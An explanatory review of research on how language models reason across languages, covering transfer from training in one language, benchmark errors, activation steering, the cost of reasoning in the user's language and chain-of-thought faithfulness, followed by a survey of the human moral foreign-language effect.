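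Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to a change in the reasoning language. After reinforcement learning on German problems, the model stopped answering German questions in German entirely on the harder test. When they also rewarded it for keeping to the language of the question, its average across six languages fell from 61.4 to 52.0 per cent, an example of how reasoning in the user's own language can lower performance. The German training therefore became practice at reading German and reasoning in another language, similar to the training that Dobler and colleagues set up deliberately.

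They also suggest that German training preserved more of what the model had learned in pretraining, because it moved the model's activations less than English training did. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the last layer, where processing is most language-specific, so it is weak evidence about the shared middle layers. The advantage of German also does not seem general, since in the Apple experiments English training gave the largest gains on English puzzles and hurt Qwen3-4B's performance on hard mathematics the least.

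### Adding the same problems in a second language

If training in English alone leaves a gap in other languages, a developer can translate the training problems. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer* tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English mathematics problems, then adding translations of the same problems into one to seven other languages. It tested each version of the model on 500 problems in eleven languages, with an instruction to answer in the language of the question.

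With English alone, the model averaged 54.24 per cent. Adding the Russian translations raised the average to 57.87, and the average in low-resource languages rose more, from 29.53 to 36.27. The choice of Russian mattered little, since Bengali, German and Chinese gave similar results. Further languages helped less. For two or more training languages, the researchers summarised the trend with a curve:

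accuracy = 56.98 × (number of training languages)^0.02

The curve gives 57.8 per cent for two languages and 59.4 per cent for eight, so the six extra languages together add less than half as much as the first one did. The researchers present the curve as a description of their results, not as a general law.

Translating the problems also doubles the amount of training data, which could explain the gain. To check, the researchers trained another copy on 2,000 different English problems. It reached 55.82 per cent, so extra data accounts for at most about 1.6 of the 3.6 points. Adding different problems in the second language helped less than adding translations, even though it exposed the model to more mathematics. Seeing the same problem in both languages apparently contributes to the gain. The benefit also did not require starting with English, since adding Russian translations to Chinese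 problems raised the average from 55.00 to 58.13 per cent.

Another test removed the instruction about which language to use. The model trained only on English then answered in a different language from the question's 76 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose to 57.82 per cent. The model trained with Russian added scored 58.43 per cent and almost always answered in the question's language. The advantage of adding Russian thus shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 when the models could answer in any language. The translations probably taught the model mostly how to write out its reasoning in other languages. The ability to solve the problems had largely carried over from English already.

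### Is it only familiarity with the answer format?

A model may be marked wrong on a problem it can solve, for instance because it puts its answer where the grading program doesn't look. If training in English fixes this, scores will rise in every language without any improvement in reasoning, so the apparent transfer of reasoning would mostly be a transfer of test-taking skills.

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) trained seven models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, to answer reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. The training set had 4,800 questions, and the models learned to give the number of the right answer from four options. They then tested the models on 100 questions in each of three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese,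 Korean and French).

The gains depended mainly on how badly a model had done before. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 45.3 to 78.8 per cent on average, including a 33-point gain in French. DeepSeek-V3.1, which started at 88.2 per cent, gained 2.3 points, and Qwen3-8B gained nothing. After allowing for starting scores, languages related to Arabic gained about 8 points less than unrelated ones. They should have gained most if the models had learned something about Arabic and its relatives.

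A reasoning skill shared by all languages would also produce gains in unrelated languages, so those gains alone do not favour the format explanation. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment without training. The test normally made a model choose a number immediately. When the researchers let the untrained GPT-OSS-120B write a chain of thought first, it gained 41 points, more than it had gained from the Arabic training. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained 22.8 points from reasoning and 22.0 from training. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these models could already understand the passages and that the training mostly taught them to express the answer in the required way.

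Their result leaves the question open for reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate one-digit answers, but the models in the Apple experiments reasoned before answering, so the Apple models did not have the same handicap. The Apple models could still have learned a format, and comparing pretrained models with versions that had already been post-trained gives some idea of how much this matters.

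The objection is partly right. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from about 17 to 78 per cent on easy mathematics problems in its training language, with almost the same gain in other languages, but the ordinary post-trained Qwen3-4B already scored about 81 per cent on them. The experiments with English-centric models show the same pattern. English reinforcement learning raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B from 12.00 to 22.45 per cent across four tests and eleven languages. The instruction-tuned version started at exactly 22.45 per cent and gained only about one point from the same training. The largest gains in pretrained models therefore seem to consist mostly of what ordinary post-training would have supplied, which includes a usable answer format as well as better reasoning.

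Some transfer remains in models that clearly know how to answer. Before the Apple training, Qwen3-4B solved 72.8 per cent of the English puzzles and 43.4 per cent of the Swahili ones. English training raised its German score by 9.4 points, compared with 11.0 from German training, a ratio of 0.85. It raised the Swahili score by 6.8 points, compared with 22.0 from Swahili training. That ratio is 0.31, well below the 0.54 average for all nine models. English training also improved this model by an average of 5 points on types of puzzle it had not practised, which familiarity with the trained puzzles cannot easily explain. The format objection considerably lowers the estimate of transfer to Swahili but hardly changes the estimate for German.

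Reasoning training is also limited by how well a model understands the question, a limit separate from format and transfer. On easy mathematics in Swahili, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 per cent before training, 31.8 after training on 32,000 puzzles in English, and 33.9 after training on 32,000 in Swahili. Kang and colleagues found that the same model solves most such problems once it has an English translation. It could therefore already do the mathematics, and training in either language did little to help it understand the Swahili questions.

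## Why do models still reason less accurately in some languages?

Models reason less accurately in some languages mainly because they misread the questions. Writing out their reasoning in a weaker language causes a further, smaller loss of accuracy. The strongest models now show almost no gap between languages on school mathematics, but they still show one on longer puzzles and on tasks that require them to act.

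### How large is the gap now?

Researchers have usually measured the gap with Multilingual Grade School Math, or MGSM, a set of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. Much of the gap on this test came from errors in its questions and grading. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first found that GPT-5 scored 97.6 per cent in English and 80.0 in French. The grading program treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French-style 2.000 as two instead of two thousand. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. In one faulty question, the German translation turned a discount on "every second glass" into a discount on each additional glass, which changes the answer.

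After both corrections, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored within 2 points of their best result in every language, and none did best in English. The corrected test may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the researchers looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong and reworked those questions until models could solve them. Smaller models still had a clear gap between languages. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 99.6 per cent in English and 81.2 per cent in Swahili.

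In tests from 2026, strong models also show small gaps between languages on familiar kinds of question. *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers languages of Southeast Asia, reports that Gemini-3.7-Flash fell from 99.2 per cent in English to 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and from 86.5 to 86.1 on science. Open-weight models' scores fell much further. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 66.6 per cent in English and 64.0 in Chinese. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher.

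When a model scores close to 100 per cent in every language, the test may be too easy to show a difference. Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, therefore built puzzles that could be made any length. In one, a merchant makes between 100 and 600 transactions, listed out of order, and the model must work out the merchant's final wealth. Each prompt uses about five sentence templates, which native speakers checked, so translation errors are unlikely. The four models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5.1, solved the shortest puzzles in all seven languages and failed the longest. As the puzzles got longer, accuracy usually fell sooner in other languages than in English, and soonest in Tamil and Telugu. One possible cause is that the same puzzle takes more tokens in those languages, which gives the model a longer text to search.

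Agents show a larger gap between languages on some tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored an average of 12.4 points lower in other languages than in English on execution tasks, even at the highest reasoning effort tried. On adaptability tasks, it did about equally well in English and other languages. More reasoning closed little of the execution gap, so the gap was not simply due to too little reasoning in other languages.

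### Reading, reasoning or writing?

Kang and colleagues also divided Qwen3-4B's accuracy gap between languages among three stages: understanding the problem, reasoning, and writing the reply. They measured errors in understanding by how much the model improved when given correct English translations of the problems. To measure errors in writing the reply, they took the answer from the chain of thought rather than from the reply. They attributed the remaining gap to reasoning.

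On easy problems, taking the answer from the chain of thought left the average score across ten languages at 81.1 per cent, while the translation raised it to 91.9. The pattern held on the hardest problems tested, where the translation raised the Swahili score from 28.8 to 50.4 per cent, close to the model's English score of 53.9. Kang and colleagues also found that models reasoned best in the languages they translated best into English, with a correlation of 0.95. The share they attribute to reasoning is less certain, since it would also include losses from faulty test questions.

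Models misread problems often enough to matter, but not so often that every problem needs translating. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect misreadings from the model's activations and supplied a machine translation only when it flagged one. This meant translating 19 per cent of the easy problems and raised the average to 88.0 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent from translating all of them.

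These models reasoned in English whatever the language of the question, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy they would lose by reasoning in Swahili. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. The researchers took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from 1,000 English examples, and made it reason in each of eleven languages about MGSM questions in each of the eleven. The model scored 94.4 per cent when both languages were English. The table shows its scores when one or both changed.

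| Language | English question, reasoning in this language | Question in this language, English reasoning | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.8 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Bengali | 93.2 | 86.8 | 79.2 |
| Telugu | 84.0 | 60.0 | 54.4 |
| Swahili | 84.0 | 59.6 | 44.4 |

The model's accuracy fell by about 35 points when it read the question in Swahili, and by about 10 when it read the question in English but reasoned in Swahili. Reasoning in French did not lower accuracy. The model was less accurate on questions written in French, but that loss is probably mostly an artefact, because the experiment used the uncorrected version of MGSM. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French.

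### Removing the language-specific part of an activation

If models reason in a space that all languages share, traces of the input language might interfere with their reasoning. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing some of those traces while the model ran. The idea came from neuroscience, where brain scans show that the regions people use for language stay largely inactive while they reason.

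The first step is to find the part of the activations that varies with language. The researchers ran 7,500 mathematics problems through a model in each language. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the problem, which gave one average per language. Because the problems were the same, differences between the averages should mostly reflect language. They then split each average into two parts:

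average for a language ≈ a + S × g

Here a is a list of numbers common to all languages, and S is a small set of directions along which the languages differ. The numbers in g give a language's position along each direction, so Thai and German have the same a and S but a different g. The researchers computed the directions with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of data. They also required a to be at right angles to every direction in S. The directions in S span what they call the language-specific subspace.

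The second step is to shrink the part of an activation that lies in this subspace. If h is the activation and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged, the new activation is:

h′ = h − λ × S × Sᵀ × h

S × Sᵀ × h is the part of h inside the subspace, and λ sets how much of it to remove. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 5 and 3, and the first depended only on language. With λ at 0.4, the operation would reduce the first number from 5 to 3 and leave the second unchanged.

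In the main experiment, the researchers removed up to 40 per cent of the language-specific part in the middle layers. In the later layers they set λ to zero or below so that the model would still answer in the right language. A negative λ adds language-specific information back. They changed the activations only for the prompt, not for the text the model then wrote.

They tested this on ten open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GLM families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, in English, Spanish, French, German, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. Average accuracy on MGSM rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models. For example, Qwen-2.5-Instruct-3B rose from 56.4 to 58.5 per cent, and QwQ-32B from 83.3 to 84.6. Gains were often larger on tests of commonsense and general knowledge. In a separate comparison on the 3B model, the operation raised the average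 to 59.0 per cent without any training, close to the 60.3 per cent achieved with reinforcement learning.

### Does the model reason without language, or in English?

Zhao, Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning and language processing are separable inside a model. One reason for caution is that the size of the gains is uncertain. The researchers searched over values of λ, including zero, which leaves the model unmodified, and reported the best results. The reported setting could therefore hardly do worse than the unmodified model. Scores also varied from run to run. The unmodified 3B model scores 59.6 per cent in Japanese and 60.8 in Russian in one of the paper's tables, but 56.0 and 71.2 in another. The gain in Russian is therefore 12.8 points in the first table and only 2.4 in the second.

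The operation did not reliably narrow the gap between languages either. In QwQ-32B, the English score rose from 95.6 to 97.6 per cent while the Swahili score fell from 76.4 to 74.8.

A more serious problem is that the operation may have helped models to reason in English rather than without language. When the researchers plotted the activations before and after it, those for other languages had moved towards the English ones, which hardly moved. Even the Chinese activations in a Qwen model moved towards English, although Qwen models learned from a great deal of Chinese. As the researchers removed more of the language-specific part, models also answered in English more often. In QwQ-32B, the share of Thai questions answered in Thai fell from about 90 per cent to below 40, while accuracy on Thai questions rose by more than 10 points. Schut and colleagues had already found that middle layers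 are biased towards English, and a model with that bias should do better when its activations look more English.

But switching the language of the answer cannot explain the main results. In those runs, adding language-specific information back in the later layers kept the share of answers in the right language about the same or raised it slightly. Only about 27 per cent of the Qwen3 models' output matched the language of the question to begin with, so those models could not have switched much. Scores on English questions also rose in seven of the ten models, though usually by about a point or less.

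The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that models can lose some information about the input language without reasoning worse, and may reason slightly better. It doesn't show whether the remaining information is neutral between languages or close to English. Repeating it on a model trained without English, like the small one that Harrasse and colleagues built, would help distinguish these possibilities.

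### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

People can check a model's chain of thought only if they can read it, which is a reason to want models to reason in the user's language even if they reason better in English. In 2025, doing so made models less accurate. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on questions in eleven languages and found that instructions alone often failed to make a model reason in the requested language. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning nearly always thought in English when asked to think in French about competition mathematics.

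The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the chain of thought in the requested language, stating that the model would think in that language. This raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 46 to 98 per cent on those problems, but accuracy fell from 25.5 to 17.0 per cent. The accuracy of a second 32-billion-parameter model, Skywork-OR1, fell from 44.8 to 29.6 per cent. On the much easier MGSM problems, the first model's accuracy did not fall and the second's fell by 3.5 points, so the loss depended on how hard the problems were. Training a smaller model on 100 to 250 examples in each of three languages made it follow the requested language more often but did not remove the loss in accuracy.

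Those models had little or no training in reasoning in most of the languages. Dobler and colleagues gave their models that training through reinforcement learning that rewarded either reasoning in English or reasoning in the question's language. In the languages a model had trained on, the average advantage of English reasoning was only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

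The cases left out of the comparison may explain some of the difference from the 2025 results. Reinforcement learning can reward reasoning in Swahili only if the model sometimes produces it, so Dobler and colleagues excluded a language for any model that used it in fewer than 2.5 per cent of its initial chains of thought. This left only Chinese for most of the Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained. Some gaps are also larger than the average. On easy mathematics questions in Spanish, Thai and Swahili, the smallest Gemma model scored at least 10 points higher when it reasoned in English. Still, a developer who trains a model to reason in a widely spoken language can probably offer readable reasoning in that language with a loss of a few points.

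### Do chains of thought work the same way in every language?

Two models can lose the same number of points in Telugu for different reasons, which final scores alone do not show. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also examined what the chains of thought contribute. They tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 models on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and the MGSM problems in 11.

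Making a model reason in the language of the question usually lowered accuracy in its weakest languages. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general knowledge in Yoruba fell from 26 to 8 per cent. But the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, improved from 68 to 79 per cent in Spanish and from 65 to 75 per cent in Hindi.

The researchers measured consistency as the percentage of questions a model got right in both languages, out of those it got right in at least one. For one 32-billion-parameter model, consistency was 78 per cent between English and German and 35 per cent between English and Swahili. Differences in accuracy explain much of this gap. The model got 78 per cent of the questions right in English and 38 per cent in Swahili, so its consistency between the two could not have exceeded 49 per cent.

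A more revealing test swapped chains of thought between languages. When a 14-billion-parameter model answered Telugu questions using the chains of thought it had written for the Chinese versions, it scored 87 per cent, the same as on the Chinese questions themselves. When it answered Chinese questions using its Telugu chains of thought, it scored 40 per cent, and translating those chains into English first did not help (37 per cent). The mistakes were therefore in the content of the Telugu reasoning. The swap cannot show whether the model misread the Telugu questions or reasons badly in Telugu, but the Telugu scores in the earlier table suggest that misreading matters more.

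The researchers also tested whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, a property called faithfulness. They changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and checked whether the model repeated the wrong number in its answer. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model did so for 12 per cent of English problems, 43 per cent of German ones and 60 per cent of Swahili ones. The Qwen3 models rarely did so in any language.

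Zhao, Liu and colleagues interpret more copying as greater reliance on the written reasoning, and so as greater faithfulness. It could equally be a sign of weaker checking. A model may ignore a false last line in English because the line contradicts the steps before it, in which case the model relied on the chain of thought more thoroughly than one that copied the number.

The other test, deleting the last third of the reasoning, is hard to interpret for languages the model handles poorly. In Telugu, the deletion raised the same model's accuracy by 22 points, so the end of its reasoning had been making its answers worse. A chain of thought may therefore not affect the answer in the same way in Telugu as in English, which matters to anyone who reads it to check the answer.

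### Facts that a model cannot recall in another script

A model can understand a question and reason well about it but still fail to recall a fact it learned in another language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies this with questions about local facts, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery. Models probably saw each fact in only one or a few languages during training. The paper compares five large models on two sets of questions and uses reading-test scores to account for how well each model understood each language.

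Models were 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. This gap appeared even though the models nearly always reasoned in English. Once the researchers took script into account, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

Part of the trouble was matching names across scripts. Starting Qwen3-235B's chain of thought with the key name in its original script raised its accuracy on questions that crossed scripts from 26.1 to 28.6 per cent, while its accuracy on the other questions stayed at 32.7 per cent. This closed more than a third of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the questions themselves, because a rare name can have several spellings in another script and a translator has to choose one.

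Training can improve this kind of recall a little. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a transliteration might represent. On one set of questions, this raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 18.1 to 18.9 per cent. The training was not meant to add the missing facts, so the model had probably stored some of them already but not linked them to the names in the questions.

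## Do people make different moral judgments in a second language?

In some experiments, people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the question in a second language. Psychologists call this the moral foreign-language effect. The effect was large in the study that first drew attention to it, but much smaller or absent in later work, especially among people who know the second language well.

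The experiments are a useful comparison for language models because researchers randomly assign people to a language. A difference between the groups should therefore come from the language rather than from the culture or character of the people who speak it.

### The footbridge and the switch

Most of the experiments use two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, also called the trolley dilemma, you can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, you are on a bridge over the track beside a heavy man, and you can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it.

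Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person utilitarian, because it saves the most lives, and the refusal deontological, because it follows a rule such as not killing. They call the footbridge dilemma personal, because you would use force directly on the victim, and the switch dilemma impersonal. Most people would pull the switch, but few would push the man.

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel. About half read it in their native language, and 20 per cent of them chose to push the man. The others read it in a language they had learned later, and 33 per cent of them did. The share rose in all four groups, though only from 0 to 7.5 per cent among Koreans reading English. The largest rise, 65 points, was in a group of 18 people in Israel. Without them,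 the overall figures were 21 and 31 per cent.

The researchers then gave both dilemmas to 725 students. In the footbridge dilemma, 18 per cent would push the man when reading in their native language and 44 per cent when reading in a foreign one. In the switch dilemma, the figures were 81 and 80 per cent. Some of the students were native Spanish speakers who had learned English, and the rest were native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Both groups were more willing to push in their foreign language, which suggests that the difference was not due to English itself encouraging utilitarian choices. Among the Spanish speakers, 47 per cent would push in English and 19 per cent in Spanish, while among the English speakers, 40 per cent would push in Spanish and 18 per cent in English.

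Random answers from students who misread the dilemma cannot explain the rise from 18 to 44 per cent. Guessing moves a percentage towards 50, and about four-fifths of the students would have had to guess to produce this rise. That much guessing would also have lowered the switch figure from 81 to about 56 per cent, but that figure hardly changed. Subtler misreadings might still contribute to the result.

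### Weaker emotion, more thought or weaker norms?

Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotion. When people hear childhood reprimands such as "Don't do that!" in a foreign language, their skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal, rises less than in their native language. If the thought of pushing a man is also less upsetting in a foreign language, people may give more weight to the number of lives saved.

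Another explanation is that a foreign language makes people think harder. The extra effort of reading it might prompt them to question their first reaction. But Costa and colleagues point out that extra mental load and stress can make people less utilitarian, so it is not obvious that the effort would make their choices more utilitarian.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, propose a third explanation, that social and moral rules come to mind less easily in a foreign language. People learn many of these rules as children, from adults speaking their native language. People also recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. This could explain why using a foreign language doesn't affect judgments in the switch dilemma, since children are taught not to push people but aren't taught any rule about switches.

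Geipel and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 105 Italian students. About 13 per cent would push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in Italian, compared with 40 per cent in English or German. They then tested whether emotion explained the difference, using 152 Chinese students who rated how upset, worried and sad each dilemma had made them. Reading in English instead of Chinese raised the share willing to push from 9.7 to 22.2 per cent, while the share willing to pull the switch stayed at about 57 per cent. But distress fell by the same amount in both dilemmas, about half a point on a seven-point scale. The switch dilemma was also more distressing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language affects answers to the footbridge dilemma because that dilemma is more emotional.

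The researchers also ran a mediation test to estimate how much of English's effect on the students' judgments passed through distress. If English made pushing the man more acceptable by making the students less distressed, distress should account for much of the effect. English raised the students' rating of how permissible it was to push him by 1.4 points out of seven, but the part that passed through distress was indistinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11).

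This is good evidence against the simplest form of the emotion explanation. It is not decisive, because the students rated their feelings only after making their judgments, and a rating of sadness or worry might miss a brief moment of revulsion.

The same paper's direct evidence for the norm explanation is weaker. In a third study, 72 German speakers judged whether a poor person may keep the cash from a rich person's lost wallet, which breaks a rule but arouses little emotion. They found it more permissible in English than in German (2.42 against 1.90 out of seven). They also judged a highly emotional case, whether to smother a crying baby to save a group of people hiding from soldiers, and the difference between languages was not statistically significant. But ratings were higher in English by 0.45 points for the baby and 0.52 for the wallet, so the study gives little evidence that language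 affects the two cases differently.

Research on everyday conduct gives the norm explanation more support. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of the field, people judge black lies, which are selfish or malicious, as more acceptable in a foreign language, but white lies as less acceptable. Weaker norms would explain both results, because norms condemn black lies and encourage white lies. General leniency should make both kinds of lie more acceptable. The evidence on behavior is less consistent. When participants could earn more money by lying about a private die roll, one set of experiments found that they cheated less in a foreign language, and another found no consistent effect.

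Regional languages raise a problem for both explanations. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, describe earlier research on people who grew up with both Italian and Venetian. The two languages aroused equally strong emotions, but people made more utilitarian choices in Venetian than in Italian. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) also reports an effect for both foreign and regional languages. Weaker emotion cannot explain the Venetian result. The norm explanation cannot explain it either if it depends on which language people learned as children, because these speakers learned Venetian in infancy. It could still hold if people associate rules with the settings where they use a language, such as school or public life.

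### How large is the effect?

The meta-analysis *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 97 results from 9,672 people. On average, using a foreign language shifted judgments in the utilitarian direction by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual benchmark of 0.2. The shift was 0.32 for personal dilemmas. It was 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.12 for everyday moral judgments, and neither of these two shifts was statistically significant.

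The meta-analysis *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found an effect in personal dilemmas. Hu and colleagues used it to plan their experiments, taking from it an odds ratio of 1.64, the factor by which a foreign language multiplies the odds of a utilitarian choice. If 20 per cent of people would push the man in their native language, about 29 per cent would do so in a foreign one. The result that made the effect famous, from the students in Costa and colleagues' second experiment, was unusually large, with an odds ratio of about 3.6.

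Reviewers differ slightly in how they describe the pooled effect. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, call it very small even for personal dilemmas, below the benchmark for a small effect. Hu and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to publish positive results and leave null results unpublished, in which case the true effect may be even smaller.

Preregistered studies help with that problem because researchers commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting data. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) reported two such studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, with inconsistent results. Hu and colleagues ran two more with native English speakers who were fluent in Spanish. In the first, 150 people each judged 24 dilemmas. The odds ratio for reading in Spanish was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.38, and the result did not differ significantly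 between personal and impersonal dilemmas. The second, with 121 people and different dilemmas, also found no significant effect of language.

A second language can make moral decisions slower and sometimes less confident without making them more utilitarian overall. In the first study, people reading in Spanish took longer, felt less certain and changed their minds more often when they reconsidered a dilemma. In the second, they took longer but were not significantly less certain.

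### Does it depend on how well people know the language?

Proficiency may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In Costa and colleagues' data, using a foreign language raised the share willing to push the man by 32 points among students who rated their proficiency below average, and by 20 points among the rest. Stankovic and colleagues also found a weaker effect in people who rated their reading ability highly.

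Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments and converted people's ratings of their own proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Among experiments with personal dilemmas, nearly 85 per cent found an effect of language when the group's average proficiency was below 70 per cent, and about half did when it was above. Experiments with impersonal dilemmas rarely found an effect at either level. The counts are a rough guide, since they depend on how many people each experiment tested and all 57 experiments came from 11 papers.

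The people Hu and colleagues tested would fall into the more proficient group. They rated their Spanish at about 5.5 out of 7, roughly 75 per cent on the converted scale, and had started learning it at about age seven on average. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large effect in fluent speakers, but weaker evidence about intermediate speakers.

Early bilinguals have known both languages since childhood, so they help test why the effect occurs. *Meanness trumps language* (2023) found no effect in early, highly proficient speakers of Catalan and Spanish, whose choices depended more on personality than on language. This fits any explanation based on a language being less familiar or less tied to childhood. Early learning may not be enough to remove the effect, though. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that early bilinguals' answers depended on which of their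 languages was dominant.

Comprehension is a confound in human studies too. Less proficient people probably also misunderstand more of what they read, so a stronger effect among them is hard to interpret. Stankovic and colleagues suggest that the cause is weaker emotional attachment to the language rather than poor comprehension. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) studied Russian speakers reading English and concluded that both proficiency and comprehension matter.

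### What does a utilitarian choice measure?

Someone who pushes the man in the footbridge dilemma may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be more inclined to act. The choice alone doesn't show which, because pushing him saves more lives, breaks the rule and is an action. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, separates concern for consequences (C), concern for norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

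To estimate how much consequences and norms affect people's judgments, researchers present each dilemma in four versions. In one example, you run a hospital where a student with a weak immune system has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you decide whether to give the student a medicine that would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student, an action that a norm forbids. In the other two, you decide whether to let the student leave quarantine for life-saving treatment at home, an action that a norm requires but that could spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

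The model assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability C. If not, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither consideration decides the matter, the person chooses inaction with probability I. This gives:

chance of acting = C + (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The first term, C, is included only when acting would do more good than harm, and the second, (1 − C) × N, only when a norm requires action. Suppose C is 0.2, N is 0.3 and I is 0.5. The chance of giving the fatal medicine is then 0.48 if the virus is deadly and 0.28 if it causes cramps. The difference, 0.2, equals C, the person's concern for consequences. Researchers estimate C, N and I by finding the values that best fit the answers.

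The method can change how we interpret utilitarian choices. People with strong psychopathic traits make more of these choices in trolley dilemmas. In the pooled CNI studies, they showed much less concern for norms and slightly less concern for consequences, so their choices probably don't reflect a greater concern for the common good.

A second language might affect several motives at once, in ways that cancel out in ordinary dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng tested this by pooling studies that used the CNI model, which measures these motives separately, in bilinguals who spoke Polish, German, English or Persian. Using a foreign language had correlations of −0.06 with sensitivity to consequences, −0.05 with sensitivity to norms and 0.02 with preference for inaction, none of them statistically significant. Effects that cancel out therefore probably do not explain the weak results elsewhere. However,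 the analysis included only five studies, and the confidence interval for consequences ran from −0.21 to 0.10, so using a foreign language could still modestly reduce sensitivity to consequences.

*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* cites several individual studies that do find a change, including one by Kirova and colleagues in which a foreign language reduced both utilitarian and deontological judgments, the deontological ones more. Such a pattern would not mean that people had become more utilitarian. Their values might not have changed at all, since a reader who misses the difference between a deadly virus and stomach cramps will also seem less concerned about consequences.

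### Does a second language change other kinds of reasoning?

The best-known effect outside morality concerns framing. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about the outcomes in terms of lives saved, but are more willing to gamble when they read about the same outcomes in terms of deaths. In early experiments with English, Japanese and Korean speakers, this difference shrank or disappeared when people used a foreign language.

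Other studies report that using a foreign language weakens the belief that a winning streak will continue, and *Thinking in a Non-native Language* (2020) describes weaker feelings about omens such as a broken mirror. But people do not make fewer mistakes in general when they use a foreign language. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which they were more likely to believe fake news or overlook a false detail in a question.

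The effect mostly disappears on logic and arithmetic problems. Costa and colleagues gave some of the students they tested three reasoning problems, and 60 per cent solved at least one in a foreign language, compared with 47 per cent in their native language. Later studies found no difference on the same kind of test, and one found that people judged less logically in a foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* concludes that effects tend to be absent when a task is emotionally neutral or relies mainly on numbers or logic. Even choices about risk are often unaffected when people see only a number and a pie chart instead of a described situation.

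People who know a second language well largely keep their logical skill when using it, but their judgments that draw on feelings or norms sometimes shift. This contrast is partly due to how researchers choose participants. Costa and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension check or said they understood less than half of a problem. Few experiments on models exclude languages the model handles poorly, so their results can include large losses in mathematics that the screening in these human studies would have kept out.

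### What can this suggest about language models?

The human effect is a weak basis for predictions about models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that people favour utilitarian decisions in a foreign language, but the preregistered studies and the pooled CNI results don't justify that much confidence. A model also has no childhood language or bodily emotion, and it learns all its languages from text, usually mixed together during pretraining. Even clear findings about people's skin responses or childhood memories would therefore do little to explain why a model answers differently in Hindi and English.

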